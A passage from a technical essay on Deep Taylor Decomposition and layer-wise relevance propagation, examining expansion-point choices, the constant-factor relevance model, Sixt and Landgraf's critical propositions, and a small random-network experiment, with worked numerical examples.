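| γ = 0 | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | 2.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | none | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

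All these points except the origin lie on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, where the unit switches on, so their expansions are exact. But whether x₂ counts as supporting or opposing the output still depends on which point is used. Under the w²-rule, x₂ is lower at x than at the root, so it inhibits the unit less and its relevance is positive. Under the γ-rule, x₂ is higher at x than at the root, so it inhibits the unit more and its relevance is negative.

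Some of these rules are older than DTD. In 2015, Bach and other researchers, including Montavon, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules for passing relevance backwards through a network. Montavon and colleagues write that the choice among the rules had been mainly heuristic, and they wanted DTD to give it a theoretical basis. The z⁺-rule is the same as LRP-α₁β₀, one case of a rule that passes α times the relevance to exciting inputs and −β times the relevance to inhibiting ones, where β = α − 1. According to the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, α = 2 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

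DTD originally selected a rule by the range of values that the inputs can take. Sixt and Landgraf object that this range does not determine a unique root. For instance, every expansion point in the table has non-negative coordinates and could be an input from a ReLU layer. Sixt and Landgraf add that the 2019 overview recommended mixing LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ-rule across layers, and left part of the choice to what users find understandable.

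### Why the biases should not be positive

The z⁺-rule is guaranteed to have a root among the allowed inputs only if the bias is zero or less. If the unit in the table had a bias of +2, its sum at (2, 1) would be 5, and the z⁺ root would be (−0.5, 1). A ReLU layer can't produce that point because its outputs are never negative. The unit would still be on at (0, 1), where its exciting input is zero.

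Montavon and colleagues therefore advise training networks with zero or negative biases. For networks with positive biases, the original DTD paper treats the bias as an extra input that can receive relevance. The z⁺-rule then divides the output of 5 between x₁ and the bias in the ratio 4 to 2, so x₁ receives 3.33 and the bias receives 1.67, which is not assigned to any actual input.

The original paper also notes that non-positive biases make the origin a root of a network with one hidden layer, because every unit is off there. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the origin may still be an invalid expansion point. If all biases are −1, every unit is off in a neighbourhood of the origin, so the gradient there is zero. An input with a positive output has a non-zero gradient, so it is in a different linear region from the origin.

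This objection is correct for LRP-0. In the table, the gradient at the origin is (0, 0), and using (2, −1) there makes the sum too large by 1, the size of the bias. The objection does not apply to the other rules when we use them on a single unit, because their expansion points lie on the edge of the unit's active half-space, and a negative bias only moves that edge.

### Activation times a constant

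For a network with one hidden layer and the output y = h₁ + h₂ + …, DTD needs only the single-unit formula. DTD first divides y among the hidden units. Their activations cannot be negative, so the only possible root is the point where all of them are zero, and each unit receives its own activation as relevance. This relevance is a ReLU function of the input, so any of the root-finding rules applies to it directly.

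In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden unit also depends on the layers above it. DTD handles this with a relevance model, in which the relevance of unit k is its activation a_k times a factor c_k that DTD treats as constant. Montavon and colleagues justify this by working down from the output, where the relevance equals the activation, so the factor is 1.

Suppose that R_k = c_k a_k holds in some layer, with c_k positive and constant. Then

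R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·(c_k w_jk) + c_k b_k),

where w_jk is the weight from unit j in the layer below to unit k. This is a ReLU unit with rescaled weights and a rescaled bias. Montavon and colleagues call it a relevance neuron. The rescaling does not move the unit's boundary, so R_k and a_k have the same roots, and the z⁺-rule applies as before. Adding up what unit j receives from all units k gives R_j = c_j a_j, with

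c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺·(a_k/e_k)·c_k.

Here e_k = Σ_i a_i w_ik⁺ is the total excitation of unit k. If the new factor c_j is also approximately constant, the same step applies to the next layer down.

Montavon and colleagues argue that c_j depends only weakly on a_j. The activation a_j affects c_j only through the sums inside a_k and e_k, and c_j then adds up the results over many units k, so they describe the influence of a_j as diluted by two nested sums. The 2016 summary makes the same argument for a perturbation of a single unit. The original paper reaches a similar model slightly differently. It splits the relevance into the activation, a ratio that depends on how the layer pools its units, and a term from the layers above, and then treats the ratio and the term as constant because they depend only weakly on the activations.

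This is exactly right when the units have no inhibiting inputs and no bias. In the formula for c_j, the fraction a_k/e_k is the part of a unit's excitation that remains after inhibition and the bias. Without either, the fraction is 1 whenever the unit is on, and c_j does not change. This happens in the network that computes the larger of two numbers, where every hidden unit has the factor ½. Inhibition and negative biases make the fraction vary, so a bias that guarantees a root in one layer can make the factors in the layer below vary more.

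In a larger example, an output unit averages 100 hidden activations and subtracts 0.5. If all the activations are 1, the output is 0.5 and each hidden unit has the factor 0.01·0.5 = 0.005. Setting one activation to 0 reduces that unit's factor by only 1%, so the dilution argument works in this case. But when DTD expands a hidden unit in terms of the layer below, it moves that layer's activations to a root, and other hidden units may depend on the same activations. If all 100 hidden activations fall together to 0.5, the output and every factor fall to 0. The expansion requires c_j to be constant along the whole segment from x to x̃, and the dilution argument doesn't establish this because it covers only a small change to one unit.

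### Which function has to be linear

Whether x̃ lies in the same linear region as x depends on which function we mean. There are three candidates, each of which takes the activations of the layer below unit j as its input:

- **The network function** is the output of the network. Its slope changes whenever a unit above switches on or off and this affects the output.
- **The true relevance** of unit j is c_j a_j, with c_j recalculated at every point.
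- **The relevance model** is c_j a_j, with c_j held at its value at x.

The relevance model is a constant times a single ReLU, so it is linear on the half-space where unit j is on. The root lies on the edge of that half-space, so Montavon and colleagues are right that DTD's expansion of the relevance model is always exact, with no higher-order terms. The dispute is about whether the relevance model is a good substitute for the true relevance between x and x̃.

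Sixt and Landgraf argue that no factor can be constant everywhere, because another input may produce a totally different output and therefore different amounts of relevance. They say a constant factor could be a correct local approximation if the root stays in the region where the network's gradient is constant. But the formula for the root x̃ uses only unit j's own weights and bias and the direction v_j. It doesn't account for other units switching on or off before x̃, so they expect the root will probably be in another region.

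The claim about a global constant does not contradict DTD, which requires the factor to be only approximately constant near x. The missing check is a more serious objection, because neither the tutorial nor the 2016 summary bounds how much c_j can change between x and the root.

### A worked example

Consider the network

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 1.5)

y = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

at x = (2, 1). Here h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.5 and y = 0.5. None of the biases is positive, so the network meets DTD's condition.

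Only h₁ excites the output unit, so the z⁺-rule assigns the entire relevance of 0.5 to h₁ and none to h₂. The relevance model for h₁ is therefore c₁h₁, with c₁ = 0.5/1 = 0.5.

The next step expands this relevance in terms of the inputs. The weights of h₁ are (1, −1), so the z⁺ direction is (2, 0), and the root is (2, 1) − ½·(2, 0) = (1, 1). On its active side, the relevance model has the gradient 0.5·(1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5). The difference x − x̃ is (1, 0), so the relevances are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which add up to y.

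The network function, by contrast, changes gradient between the root and x. At x, all three units are on and y = 1.5 − x₂, with gradient (0, −1). On the active side of the root, h₂ is off and y = x₁ − x₂, with gradient (1, −1). An expansion of the network around the root predicts a change of 1, but the true change is 0.5, because h₂ switches on halfway along the segment and cancels any further increase in h₁.

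In this network the true relevance of h₁ is the same function as y, because h₁ always receives the entire output. Its factor is c₁ = (h₁ − h₂)/h₁. Near the root, h₂ is 0 and c₁ is 1. Once h₂ switches on, c₁ falls, and it reaches 0.5 at x. This table follows the change along the segment:

| Point | h₁ | h₂ | c₁ | True relevance of h₁ | Relevance model, 0.5·h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just past the root (1, 1) | almost 0 | 0 | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
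| (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The relevance model is wrong by half at the midpoint but correct at both ends. It is zero at the root because h₁ is zero there, and it is correct at x because DTD calculates c₁ at x. The relevances must therefore add up to y regardless of the model's error between those points, so conservation does not show that the expansion was valid for the network or for the true relevance.

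The original paper also describes a relevance model in which such an error would be visible. Montavon and colleagues train a small additional network to predict each unit's relevance from the activations below it, and then expand that network. If its prediction is wrong, the relevances no longer add up exactly. In their tests, the relevances nearly added up in this trained version and added up exactly in the version that needs no training, and the heatmaps were of similar quality. The training-free version gets an exact sum because it sets its factor to reproduce the relevance at x, so the exact sum is not a point in its favour.

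Removing the biases would not help. Replacing h₂ with max(0, x₁ − 1.5x₂) would not change any value along this segment, because x₂ stays at 1, so the root of h₁ would still lie in another region. The guarantee for the first-order expansion of a whole bias-free network holds only for points on the line from x to the origin, and the z⁺ root is usually not on that line.

The mismatch does not affect the final answer in this example because only x₁ differs between the root and x, so x₁ must receive the whole change of 0.5. With a second exciting input, the split can also be wrong. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₃ − x₂), leave the rest unchanged, and take x = (2, 1, 2). The output is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the z⁺ root of h₁ is (0.5, 1, 0.5). DTD gives 1.25 each to x₁ and x₃. But x₁ also increases h₂, which lowers the output, while x₃ does not affect h₂. Integrated gradients between the same two points assign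 1 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₃. DTD does not capture this difference because h₂ received no relevance to pass back, and the frozen factor reduces the credit of both inputs equally.

LRP-0 explains the original two-input example very differently. It assigns 0 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, the same as gradient×input. Those relevances correctly describe the slopes at x, where a small change in x₁ has no effect, but they add up to −1 instead of 0.5.

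### When the factor is constant

The critics test whether x̃ and x share a region of the network, which is not quite the condition the relevance model requires. Suppose the output in the worked example were h₁ + h₂. The factor of h₁ would then be 1 everywhere, so DTD's expansion of the true relevance of h₁ would be exact. But x̃ and x would lie in different regions of the network, because h₂ switches on between them and changes the network's gradient from (1, −1) near the root of h₁ to (2, −1) at x.

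Conversely, two points can share a region and still have different factors. In the original example, the points (2, 1) and (3, 1) have the same activation pattern and the same gradient, but the factor c₁ drops from 0.5 at the first point to 0.25 at the second, because h₁ grows from 1 to 2 while the output stays at 0.5. Sixt and Landgraf's remark fits LRP-0 better, because under that rule a unit's factor is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation, which does not change as long as the activation pattern stays the same.

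The z⁺-rule has another complication. With several exciting units, each share is a ratio. For the output max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃), the true relevance of h₁ is

h₁ − h₁h₃/(h₁ + h₂)

while the output is on. If h₃ is on, this function is curved even where the network is perfectly linear. Staying in one region of the network therefore does not make its first-order expansion exact.

A negative bias in a higher layer can make the mismatch as large as possible. Let h = max(0, x) and y = max(0, h − 1), and take x = 3. The output is 2 and the factor of h is 2/3. The root of h is x = 0, but the output already reaches zero at x = 1. At x = 0, the true relevance is flat, so its expansion gives 0, while the relevance model has a slope of 2/3 and assigns the full output of 2 to x. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to the origin thus also applies to a rule that searches for the root of each unit.

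These small networks are unfavourable to DTD because they have too few units for any dilution. In a wide network, a factor may change much less between x and the root. We would have to measure how much it changes, because the total relevance does not show this.

### Relevance models for other classifiers

Researchers still use relevance models with constant factors. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, including Montavon, 2025) applies LRP to two older kinds of classifier, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines. The k-nearest-neighbours method assigns an input to the majority class among the k most similar training examples. A support vector machine compares the input with a weighted selection of training examples.

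They first rewrite each classifier as a neural network that makes the same decisions. Its first layer has one linear unit for each pair of a positive example u_i and a negative example u_j:

z_ij = (x − m_ij)·w_ij + b_ij,

where m_ij is the midpoint between the two examples and w_ij = 2(u_i − u_j). The nearest-neighbours version has no bias b_ij, so z_ij is positive exactly when x is closer to the positive example. Further layers combine these values into an output g(x).

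In the backward pass, the pair (i, j) receives the relevance p_i p_j g(x), where p_i and p_j are weights for the two examples. All three factors depend on x in complicated ways, so Bley and colleagues replace the relevance with p_i p_j z_ij and treat p_i p_j as locally constant. They say this is especially accurate when one pair dominates, or when examples of the same class are close together and the classes are far apart. This relevance model approximates more than DTD's model does, because it also replaces g(x) with z_ij, and so it may not match the relevance even at x.

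Since z_ij is linear everywhere, the expansion of this model is exact around any point. Bley and colleagues choose the point η·m_ij, with η between 0 and 1. For the nearest-neighbours version, η = 1 gives a root. For the support vector machine, η = 0 gives gradient×input on the rewritten network.

The choice of η makes a large difference to the relevance. Suppose there is only one input, with a positive example at 3, a negative example at 1, and x = 3.5. The midpoint is 2, the weight is 4, and z = 1.5·4 = 6. The relevance is 6 for η = 1, 10 for η = 0.5 and 14 for η = 0. All three expansions are exact, but for η = 0.5 and η = 0 the expansion point is not a root, and the relevance omits the constant term.

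Bley and colleagues choose η by removing inputs in order of relevance and measuring how soon the classification changes. Intermediate values of η gave the most accurate explanations by this measure, though nearly linear support vector machines did best with η = 0. The supplementary analysis shows how to keep the model linear when a support vector machine has an additional constant, by placing an artificial example at x and treating its position as fixed. It does not bound the error from holding p_i p_j constant.

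## What has been proved about expanding layer by layer

Sixt and Landgraf prove four propositions about Deep Taylor Decomposition in its general form, before the relevance model simplifies it. In this form the relevance of each unit is a function of the layer below, and DTD expands that function itself:

R_i(a) = Σ_j ∂R_j/∂a_i(ã⁽ʲ⁾) · (a_i − ã_i⁽ʲ⁾).

Here a is the vector of activations of one layer, R_j is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, and ã⁽ʲ⁾ is the expansion point for R_j. The recursion starts at the output, whose relevance equals its value. An expansion point is admissible if it and a lie in the same linear region of R_j.

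This version requires a lot of computation. The slope of R_j at ã⁽ʲ⁾ depends on the expansion points that the higher layers would have if their input were ã⁽ʲ⁾ instead of a, so every expansion requires new searches in those layers. The relevance model avoids this by treating a factor as constant. The propositions therefore apply to the theory behind DTD's rules, and only partly to the rules themselves.

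### Proposition 1: no larger region

One might hope that working layer by layer leaves more room for the expansion points. Proposition 1 denies it:

N_R(a) ⊆ N_f(a).

The region around a where a layer's relevances are linear lies within the region where the network, as a function of that layer's activations, is linear. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the expansion points must lie in the same linear region as the input.

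Their proof fixes the expansion points and works down from the output. At the top layer, the relevance equals the output, so the two regions are the same. The proof then assumes that the inclusion holds for one layer and concludes, without justification, that it also holds for the layer below.

If every expansion is exact and every expansion point is a true root, relevance is conserved, meaning that the relevances in each layer add up to the output for every a, not only for the input being explained. A sum of functions with constant gradients also has a constant gradient, so the network is linear wherever all the relevances in a layer are linear. This argument holds even when the roots vary with the input.

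The proposition does need true roots, which the recursion does not require. Take a network with one positive input a, hidden units h₁ = a and h₂ = max(0, a − 1), and output h₁ + h₂. Its slope rises from 1 to 2 at a = 1. Each hidden unit receives its own activation as relevance. Below a = 1, expanding h₁ around 0 gives the input a relevance of a. Above a = 1, expanding h₁ around (a − 1)/2 and h₂ around (a + 1)/2, both admissible points, gives the input (a + 1)/2 + (a − 1)/2 = a. The relevance is therefore linear across the network's kink, contrary to the proposition, but above a = 1 it falls short of the output by a − 1.

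A second problem remains even with true roots. The inclusion concerns all the relevances of a layer together, but each expansion point only has to work for its own R_j. In the previous section's example with the output h₁ + h₂, an expansion of h₁ can stay exact even if h₂ switches on along the way. Sixt and Landgraf make the same point about networks with one hidden layer, where they accept any expansion point in the half-space in which unit j is on. That half-space usually contains many linear regions of the network, so expanding unit by unit allows a wider choice of expansion points.

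### Proposition 2: fixed expansion points

Suppose the expansion points are admissible and locally constant, meaning that they stay where they are when the input changes slightly. Proposition 2 then gives the relevances of the inputs as

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With x̃ = 0 and R(0) = 0, this is gradient×input.

The proof differentiates the recursion. Within the region, the slope is constant and the expansion point does not move, so R_i changes only through a_i, at a rate equal to the slope. Because a and ã share a region, the slope can be evaluated at a. Each further layer multiplies the result by its own slopes, and by the chain rule the product at the input layer is the gradient of the network.

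The formula contains a single x̃, but the recursion has one expansion point for each unit above. This makes a difference. Let

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and take x = (2, 1), where f = 3 + 1 = 4 and the gradient is (2, 0). Expand the first unit around (1, −1) and the second around (1, 1). Both points are roots of their units and lie on the edge of the region that contains x. The first unit gives relevances of 1 and 2, the second gives 1 and 0, and the totals are 2 and 2. According to the printed formula, x₂ would have to receive nothing, because the output's slope with respect to x₂ is zero.

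The result that does hold for separate expansion points is

R_i(x) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i − k_i,

where k_i is constant as long as the expansion points stay put. In the example k₁ is 2 and k₂ is −2. Relevances of this kind change at the same rate as gradient×input but may differ from it by a fixed amount for each input.

Sixt and Landgraf consider one fixed point per region a valid and even desirable choice, since it would take only one search per region. The theory also doesn't require the points to vary continuously from region to region. They see a contradiction here, because DTD was meant to be more stable than the gradient. But LRP-0 is the only rule in the previous section that uses a fixed point. The roots of the other rules move with x, and for them Proposition 2 shows only that the theory would also allow a result close to gradient×input.

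### Proposition 3: moving expansion points

Let s_jm be the slope of R_m, a relevance in the layer above, with respect to a_j. If the expansion points depend on a, the relevance of unit j is

R_j(a) = Σ_m s_jm · (a_j − ã_j⁽ᵐ⁾(a)),

and its derivatives are

∂R_j/∂a_k = Σ_m s_jm · (δ_jk − ∂ã_j⁽ᵐ⁾/∂a_k),

where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The expansion one layer further down uses these derivatives as its slopes. The relevances there depend not only on where the expansion points lie but also on how fast they move. (The printed formula omits the derivative of the layer in between, which does not affect this conclusion.)

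Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory restricts where an expansion point may lie but not how it moves as the input changes. They conclude that one could choose the point's derivatives to produce any explanation, and they call a theory that can justify anything "clearly insufficient". They give no example, and "any" is too strong. If the points are admissible true roots, the relevances must add up to the output. An input with no connection to an active unit also gets zero relevance, whichever roots are chosen.

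A small network shows how much freedom is left. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₂)

y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1)

and take x = (2, 2), where y = 3. The network treats its two inputs alike, so the natural split is 1.5 each. Suppose that roots may not contain negative numbers, as DTD recommends for ReLU layers. The roots of y in terms of the hidden units are then the points (s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1, and they give hidden relevances of 2 − s and 1 + s. Each unit receives between 1 and 2, so at this stage the choice of root has only a moderate effect.

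Now let s depend on the hidden activations,

s = 0.5 + κ(h₁ + h₂ − 4),

cut off at 0 and 1 so that the root never becomes negative. The number κ is free. At x we still have s = 0.5, and each hidden unit receives 1.5. The hidden relevances, as functions of the input, are

R₁ = x₁ − s

R₂ = x₂ − 1 + s.

We can expand R₁ around (0.5, 3.5) and R₂ around (3.5, 0.5). Both points are true roots with no negative coordinates. They and x lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4, and both relevances are linear in a strip around that line. All the expansions are exact.

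| Relevance passed down from | To x₁ | To x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.5 − 1.5κ | 1.5κ | 1.5 |
| h₂ | −1.5κ | 1.5 + 1.5κ | 1.5 |
| both | 1.5 − 3κ | 1.5 + 3κ | 3 |

With κ = 0, the inputs share the output equally. With κ = 0.5 all of it goes to x₂, with κ = −0.5 all of it goes to x₁, and with κ = 2 the relevances are −4.5 and 7.5. Varying κ can produce any pair of relevances that adds up to 3. The objection therefore still holds in a slightly weaker form: in this network, the theory can justify any explanation with the correct total.

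No one would propose this root function in practice, and a requirement to take the nearest root would exclude it. But DTD only recommends certain directions, and its own z⁺ and γ rules do not generally choose the nearest root. The rules in use also treat the factor in the relevance model as constant, so the derivatives of their roots never enter the calculation. Each rule gives one definite answer, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that answer to the others, which weakens DTD as evidence that a particular rule is correct.

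### Proposition 4: smooth activations

A smooth activation function would remove the boundaries between linear regions. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a rounded version of the ReLU that approaches 0 for very negative z and z for large positive z. Taylor's theorem applies between any two input points of a softplus network, so the expansion point is not restricted to a particular region.

The difficulty is that the slopes now vary from point to point. When DTD differentiates a relevance to expand it in the next layer down, the product rule adds the term

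∂/∂a_k [∂R_m/∂a_j(ã⁽ᵐ⁾(a))] · (a_j − ã_j⁽ᵐ⁾(a)),

which contains second derivatives. The layer below differentiates this term again, and a network with n layers ends up with derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf write that it is unclear how such chains behave. In ReLU networks the term is zero as long as the points are admissible.

The proposition leaves out a condition. The bracket contains the slope at the expansion point, which changes with a only if the expansion point does. If the expansion point is locally constant, the extra term disappears and only first derivatives remain.

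The expansion is still inexact. Sixt and Landgraf suspect that a good approximation might take an unreasonable number of higher-order terms, and in some cases no number is enough. For example, expanding softplus around z̃ = −2 gives a first-order estimate of 0.60 at z = 2, where the true value is 2.13. The full Taylor series converges only up to a distance of about 3.72 from −2, and z = 2 is 4 away, so adding terms eventually makes the estimate worse. For the sharper function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, the series around −2 converges up to a distance of √(4 + π²/β²). As β grows and the curve approaches a ReLU, this distance shrinks to 2, which is the distance from −2 to the kink. Rounding the kink therefore relaxes the limit on the expansion point in this example but does not remove it.

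Higher-order terms would also be hard to use in an explanation. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) notes that DTD keeps only the first-order terms. A second-order term can contain the product (x₁ − x̃₁)(x₂ − x̃₂), and Taylor's theorem doesn't determine how to divide it between x₁ and x₂. Softplus is never zero, so a single softplus unit has no root.

### The case for leaving the region

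For ReLU networks, the propositions seem to pose a dilemma. Expansion points that respect the region give something close to the gradient, provided they are fixed, while points outside it lose the theorem's guarantee. The best argument for accepting that loss is older than the critique. Montavon and colleagues require explanations to be continuous, meaning that two nearly equivalent inputs should have nearly equivalent explanations. They measure violations by the largest value of

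‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂,

the total change in the relevances divided by the distance between the inputs. Explanations built directly on a ReLU network's gradient usually jump at the border between two regions.

Their example is the network mentioned in the previous section that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½·max(0, x₁ + x₂).

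At (3, 1), the three hidden units have activations 2, 0 and 4. The output is 3, and the units receive relevances of 1, 0 and 2. Only x₁ contributes positively to the first unit, so the z⁺-rule passes all of that unit's relevance to x₁. The rule splits the third unit's relevance between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 3 to 1. In total, x₁ receives 2.5 and x₂ receives 0.5.

Between (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2), gradient×input changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the ratio above is about 28. The ratio grows without limit as the two points approach each other from opposite sides of the diagonal. DTD's relevances change only from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05), and its ratio never exceeds √2. Integrated gradients from the origin jump as gradient×input does, because the segment from the origin to each point stays on one side of the diagonal.

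But DTD's roots do not leave the region in this example. At (3, 1), the first unit has its root at (1, 1) and the third at (0, 0), both on the edge of the region where x₁ > x₂. DTD avoids the jump because it uses a different root for each unit, and because the first unit's root, (x₂, x₂), moves with the input. A single expansion of the whole network can credit only x₁ on one side of the diagonal and only x₂ on the other, so it is continuous only if the relevances fall to zero at the diagonal. The example therefore shows how admissible points that move sensibly with the input can avoid the dilemma, and it gives no reason to leave the region.

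A better argument for leaving comes from the network in the previous section,

y = max(0, max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − 1.5)).

If x₂ stays at 1 and x₁ rises past 1.5, the root (1, 1) is no longer in the input's linear region. Gradient×input jumps from (1.5, −1) to (0, −1), although the output stays at 0.5 from there on. DTD still attributes the whole output to x₁, whereas expanding the network around an admissible point would attribute none of it to x₁. DTD's attribution reflects the fact that reducing x₁ from 2 to 1 would reduce the output to zero.

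Montavon and colleagues also tested continuity on a convolutional network trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They moved a "2" from left to right across the image and added up the relevances in each quarter of the picture. The network's output varied little. Sensitivity analysis and gradient×input scores varied strongly, and only DTD's relevances were reasonably continuous.

Continuity is a modest requirement, though, because spreading the output evenly over all the pixels also satisfies it, as do some heatmaps that barely change with the class being explained. DTD also does not guarantee continuity for every network design. Max-pooling units pass on the largest of several activations, and the original LRP rule gives that activation all the relevance, so the relevance jumps when another activation becomes the largest. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance in proportion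 to the activations instead, which is continuous.

Both rules compute their answer from the way the network is wired, which raises a further difficulty. The following networks all output the larger of x₁ and x₂ for positive inputs:

| How the network computes max(x₁, x₂) | Relevances at (3, 1) | Relevances at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| three hidden units, as above | 2.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 2 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
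| one max-pooling unit, proportional rule | 2.25 and 0.75 | 1 and 1 |

Each of the three explanations is continuous and adds up to the output, but they differ, and the second attributes the whole output to x₂ when the inputs are equal. Gradient×input is (3, 0) at (3, 1) for every version, because the gradient depends only on the function.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) reports that many explanation methods violate this property, implementation invariance. It attributes the violations to layer types without explanation rules, such as batch normalisation, and merges these layers into their neighbours without changing the network's function. Merging would not make the explanations for the networks in the table agree, because those networks contain no such layers.

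### Other criticism and later work

The earlier paper *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) considered whether first-order errors might explain why LRP's heatmaps look alike for different classes. It proved that, under DTD's assumption about relevance, including all the higher-order terms gives the same rules. This is expected, because the expansion of the relevance model is already exact without them. The paper nevertheless called DTD's theoretical foundation inappropriate.

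LRP's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply to the four propositions. Their 2025 paper *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* presents LRP as a set of rules that conserve relevance from layer to layer. Relevance passes through an activation function unchanged, so this step needs no expansion point and the question of regions does not arise. But conservation does not determine how to divide the relevance, since every value of κ in the example for Proposition 3 conserves it.

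Some rules for explaining transformers, the architecture behind current language models, still rely on DTD. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, uses DTD for layers that multiply two signals and for softmax layers, which turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The paper acknowledges that the expansions may introduce errors when activations interact nonlinearly. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) includes the error in its formula, as part of a constant that also contains the bias. This makes the assumption explicit but does not limit the size of the error.

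Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to repair DTD and pointed to other methods, such as measuring which information can be deleted without changing the output. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) attempts a repair. It accepts that roots can lie outside the region where the network is linear and that DTD may fail as a result. Its method learns how to find roots by gradient descent and constrains the final choice, and it reports significantly better explanations for a range of classifiers. This addresses region mismatch, but by Proposition 3, many explanations can remain even when every root is admissible. An optimisation can select one of them, but the justification for that choice then depends on the quantity being optimised, not on Taylor's theorem.

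## A direct test on a small random network

DTD's rules give an expansion point for each unit but include no check of which linear region it falls in. Sixt and Landgraf computed these points explicitly for a small network and compared gradients to measure how often the points fall outside the input's region.

### The experiment

Sixt and Landgraf tested a network with ten inputs and three linear layers of ten units, each followed by ReLUs. They set its weights at random and did not train it. All the biases were zero or negative, as Montavon and colleagues recommend, so the network met DTD's condition. Sixt and Landgraf then drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was greater than 0.1.

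LRP programs normally don't compute the expansion points, because the relevance formulas don't need them. Sixt and Landgraf wrote a version that computes the point for each unit and then takes the slopes there. They made one simplification, also found in DTD's relevance model, by taking the relevance of the higher layers from the actual input instead of recalculating it at each expansion point. They tested LRP-0, the γ-rule with γ = 1, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule. Their relevances differed by less than 10⁻⁸ from those of Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks.

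For one explained output, such a network has up to 21 expansion points per input: one for each of the ten units in the first layer, one for each of the ten in the second, and one for the output unit. If an expansion point lies in the same linear region as the input, the network's gradient is the same at both points.

The gradients matched at fewer than 100% of the points under every rule, and at 38.70% under the γ-rule. Sixt and Landgraf also counted the points where the network's output was exactly the same as at the input. They expected none, since moving to a root should change the output, but found 13.85% under the γ-rule. These are percentages of expansion points, not inputs, because 13.85% of 1,000 inputs would not be a whole number.

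No experiment was necessary for LRP-0 because, if every bias is negative, the origin is never in the linear region of an input with a positive output.

### Which points the test used

Sixt and Landgraf's formula for the root lowers a unit's weighted sum by the unit's activation, which brings the sum to zero, but their pseudocode lowers it by the unit's relevance. The two amounts are equal for the output unit but usually differ in the layers below.

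Take the network from the worked example for DTD,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 1.5)

y = max(0, h₁ − h₂),

now at x = (3, 1). Here h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1.5 and y = 0.5. The z⁺-rule gives the whole relevance of 0.5 to h₁ and then expands h₁ by lowering x₁:

| | Formula in the text | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in h₁ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expansion point | (1, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| Slopes used for the relevances | (0.25, −0.25) | (1, −1) |
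| Relevances of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Network's gradient at the expansion point | (1, −1) on the active side | (0, −1) |
| Network's gradient at x | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Same linear region as x? | no | yes |

Both versions produce the same relevances because the pseudocode moves a quarter of the distance and uses slopes four times as steep. But they lead to opposite answers to the experiment's question. The agreement with Captum therefore confirms the relevances but not the positions of the points.

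If the program followed the pseudocode, the published figures could be too high or too low for true roots. When a unit's relevance is smaller than its activation, the pseudocode picks a point between the input and the root. Activation regions are convex, so if the root is on the boundary of the input's region, this point is in the region too. This makes the test more lenient than testing the root. When the relevance is larger than the activation, the pseudocode picks a point past the root, where the unit is off. The gradient there will almost always differ from the gradient at the input, even if the root is on the boundary of the input's region.

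The pseudocode may also explain why some points leave the output unchanged. If a unit has no relevance, for instance because it is off, the pseudocode moves the input by zero, so the expansion point is the input itself. Two different points can have exactly the same output if changes in the units cancel, as between (3, 1) and (2.5, 1) in the example, but exact cancellation is very unlikely with random weights.

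Sixt and Landgraf object that points with an unchanged output "do not explain the output". A unit without relevance has nothing to explain, so an unchanged output would not be a defect there. They do not say whether they excluded such units. If they included some, and these account for the whole 13.85%, then the gradients at those points matched automatically. Among the remaining points, the share with matching gradients would be (38.70 − 13.85)/(100 − 13.85), or about 29%.

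### Gradients on a boundary

Software usually returns the off-side gradient at a unit's boundary, where the true roots lie, and this can make a valid root look invalid.

For example, a network might consist of the single unit max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). At the input (2, 1), its gradient is (2, −1). The z⁺ root is (1, 1), where the sum is zero, so the software returns (0, 0) as the gradient. Comparing gradients therefore places the two points in different regions, even though the expansion is exact. If this happened at every root, the network would score 0% instead of the correct 100%. When the arithmetic is not exact, rounding can leave the sum slightly above or below zero, and the result depends on which.

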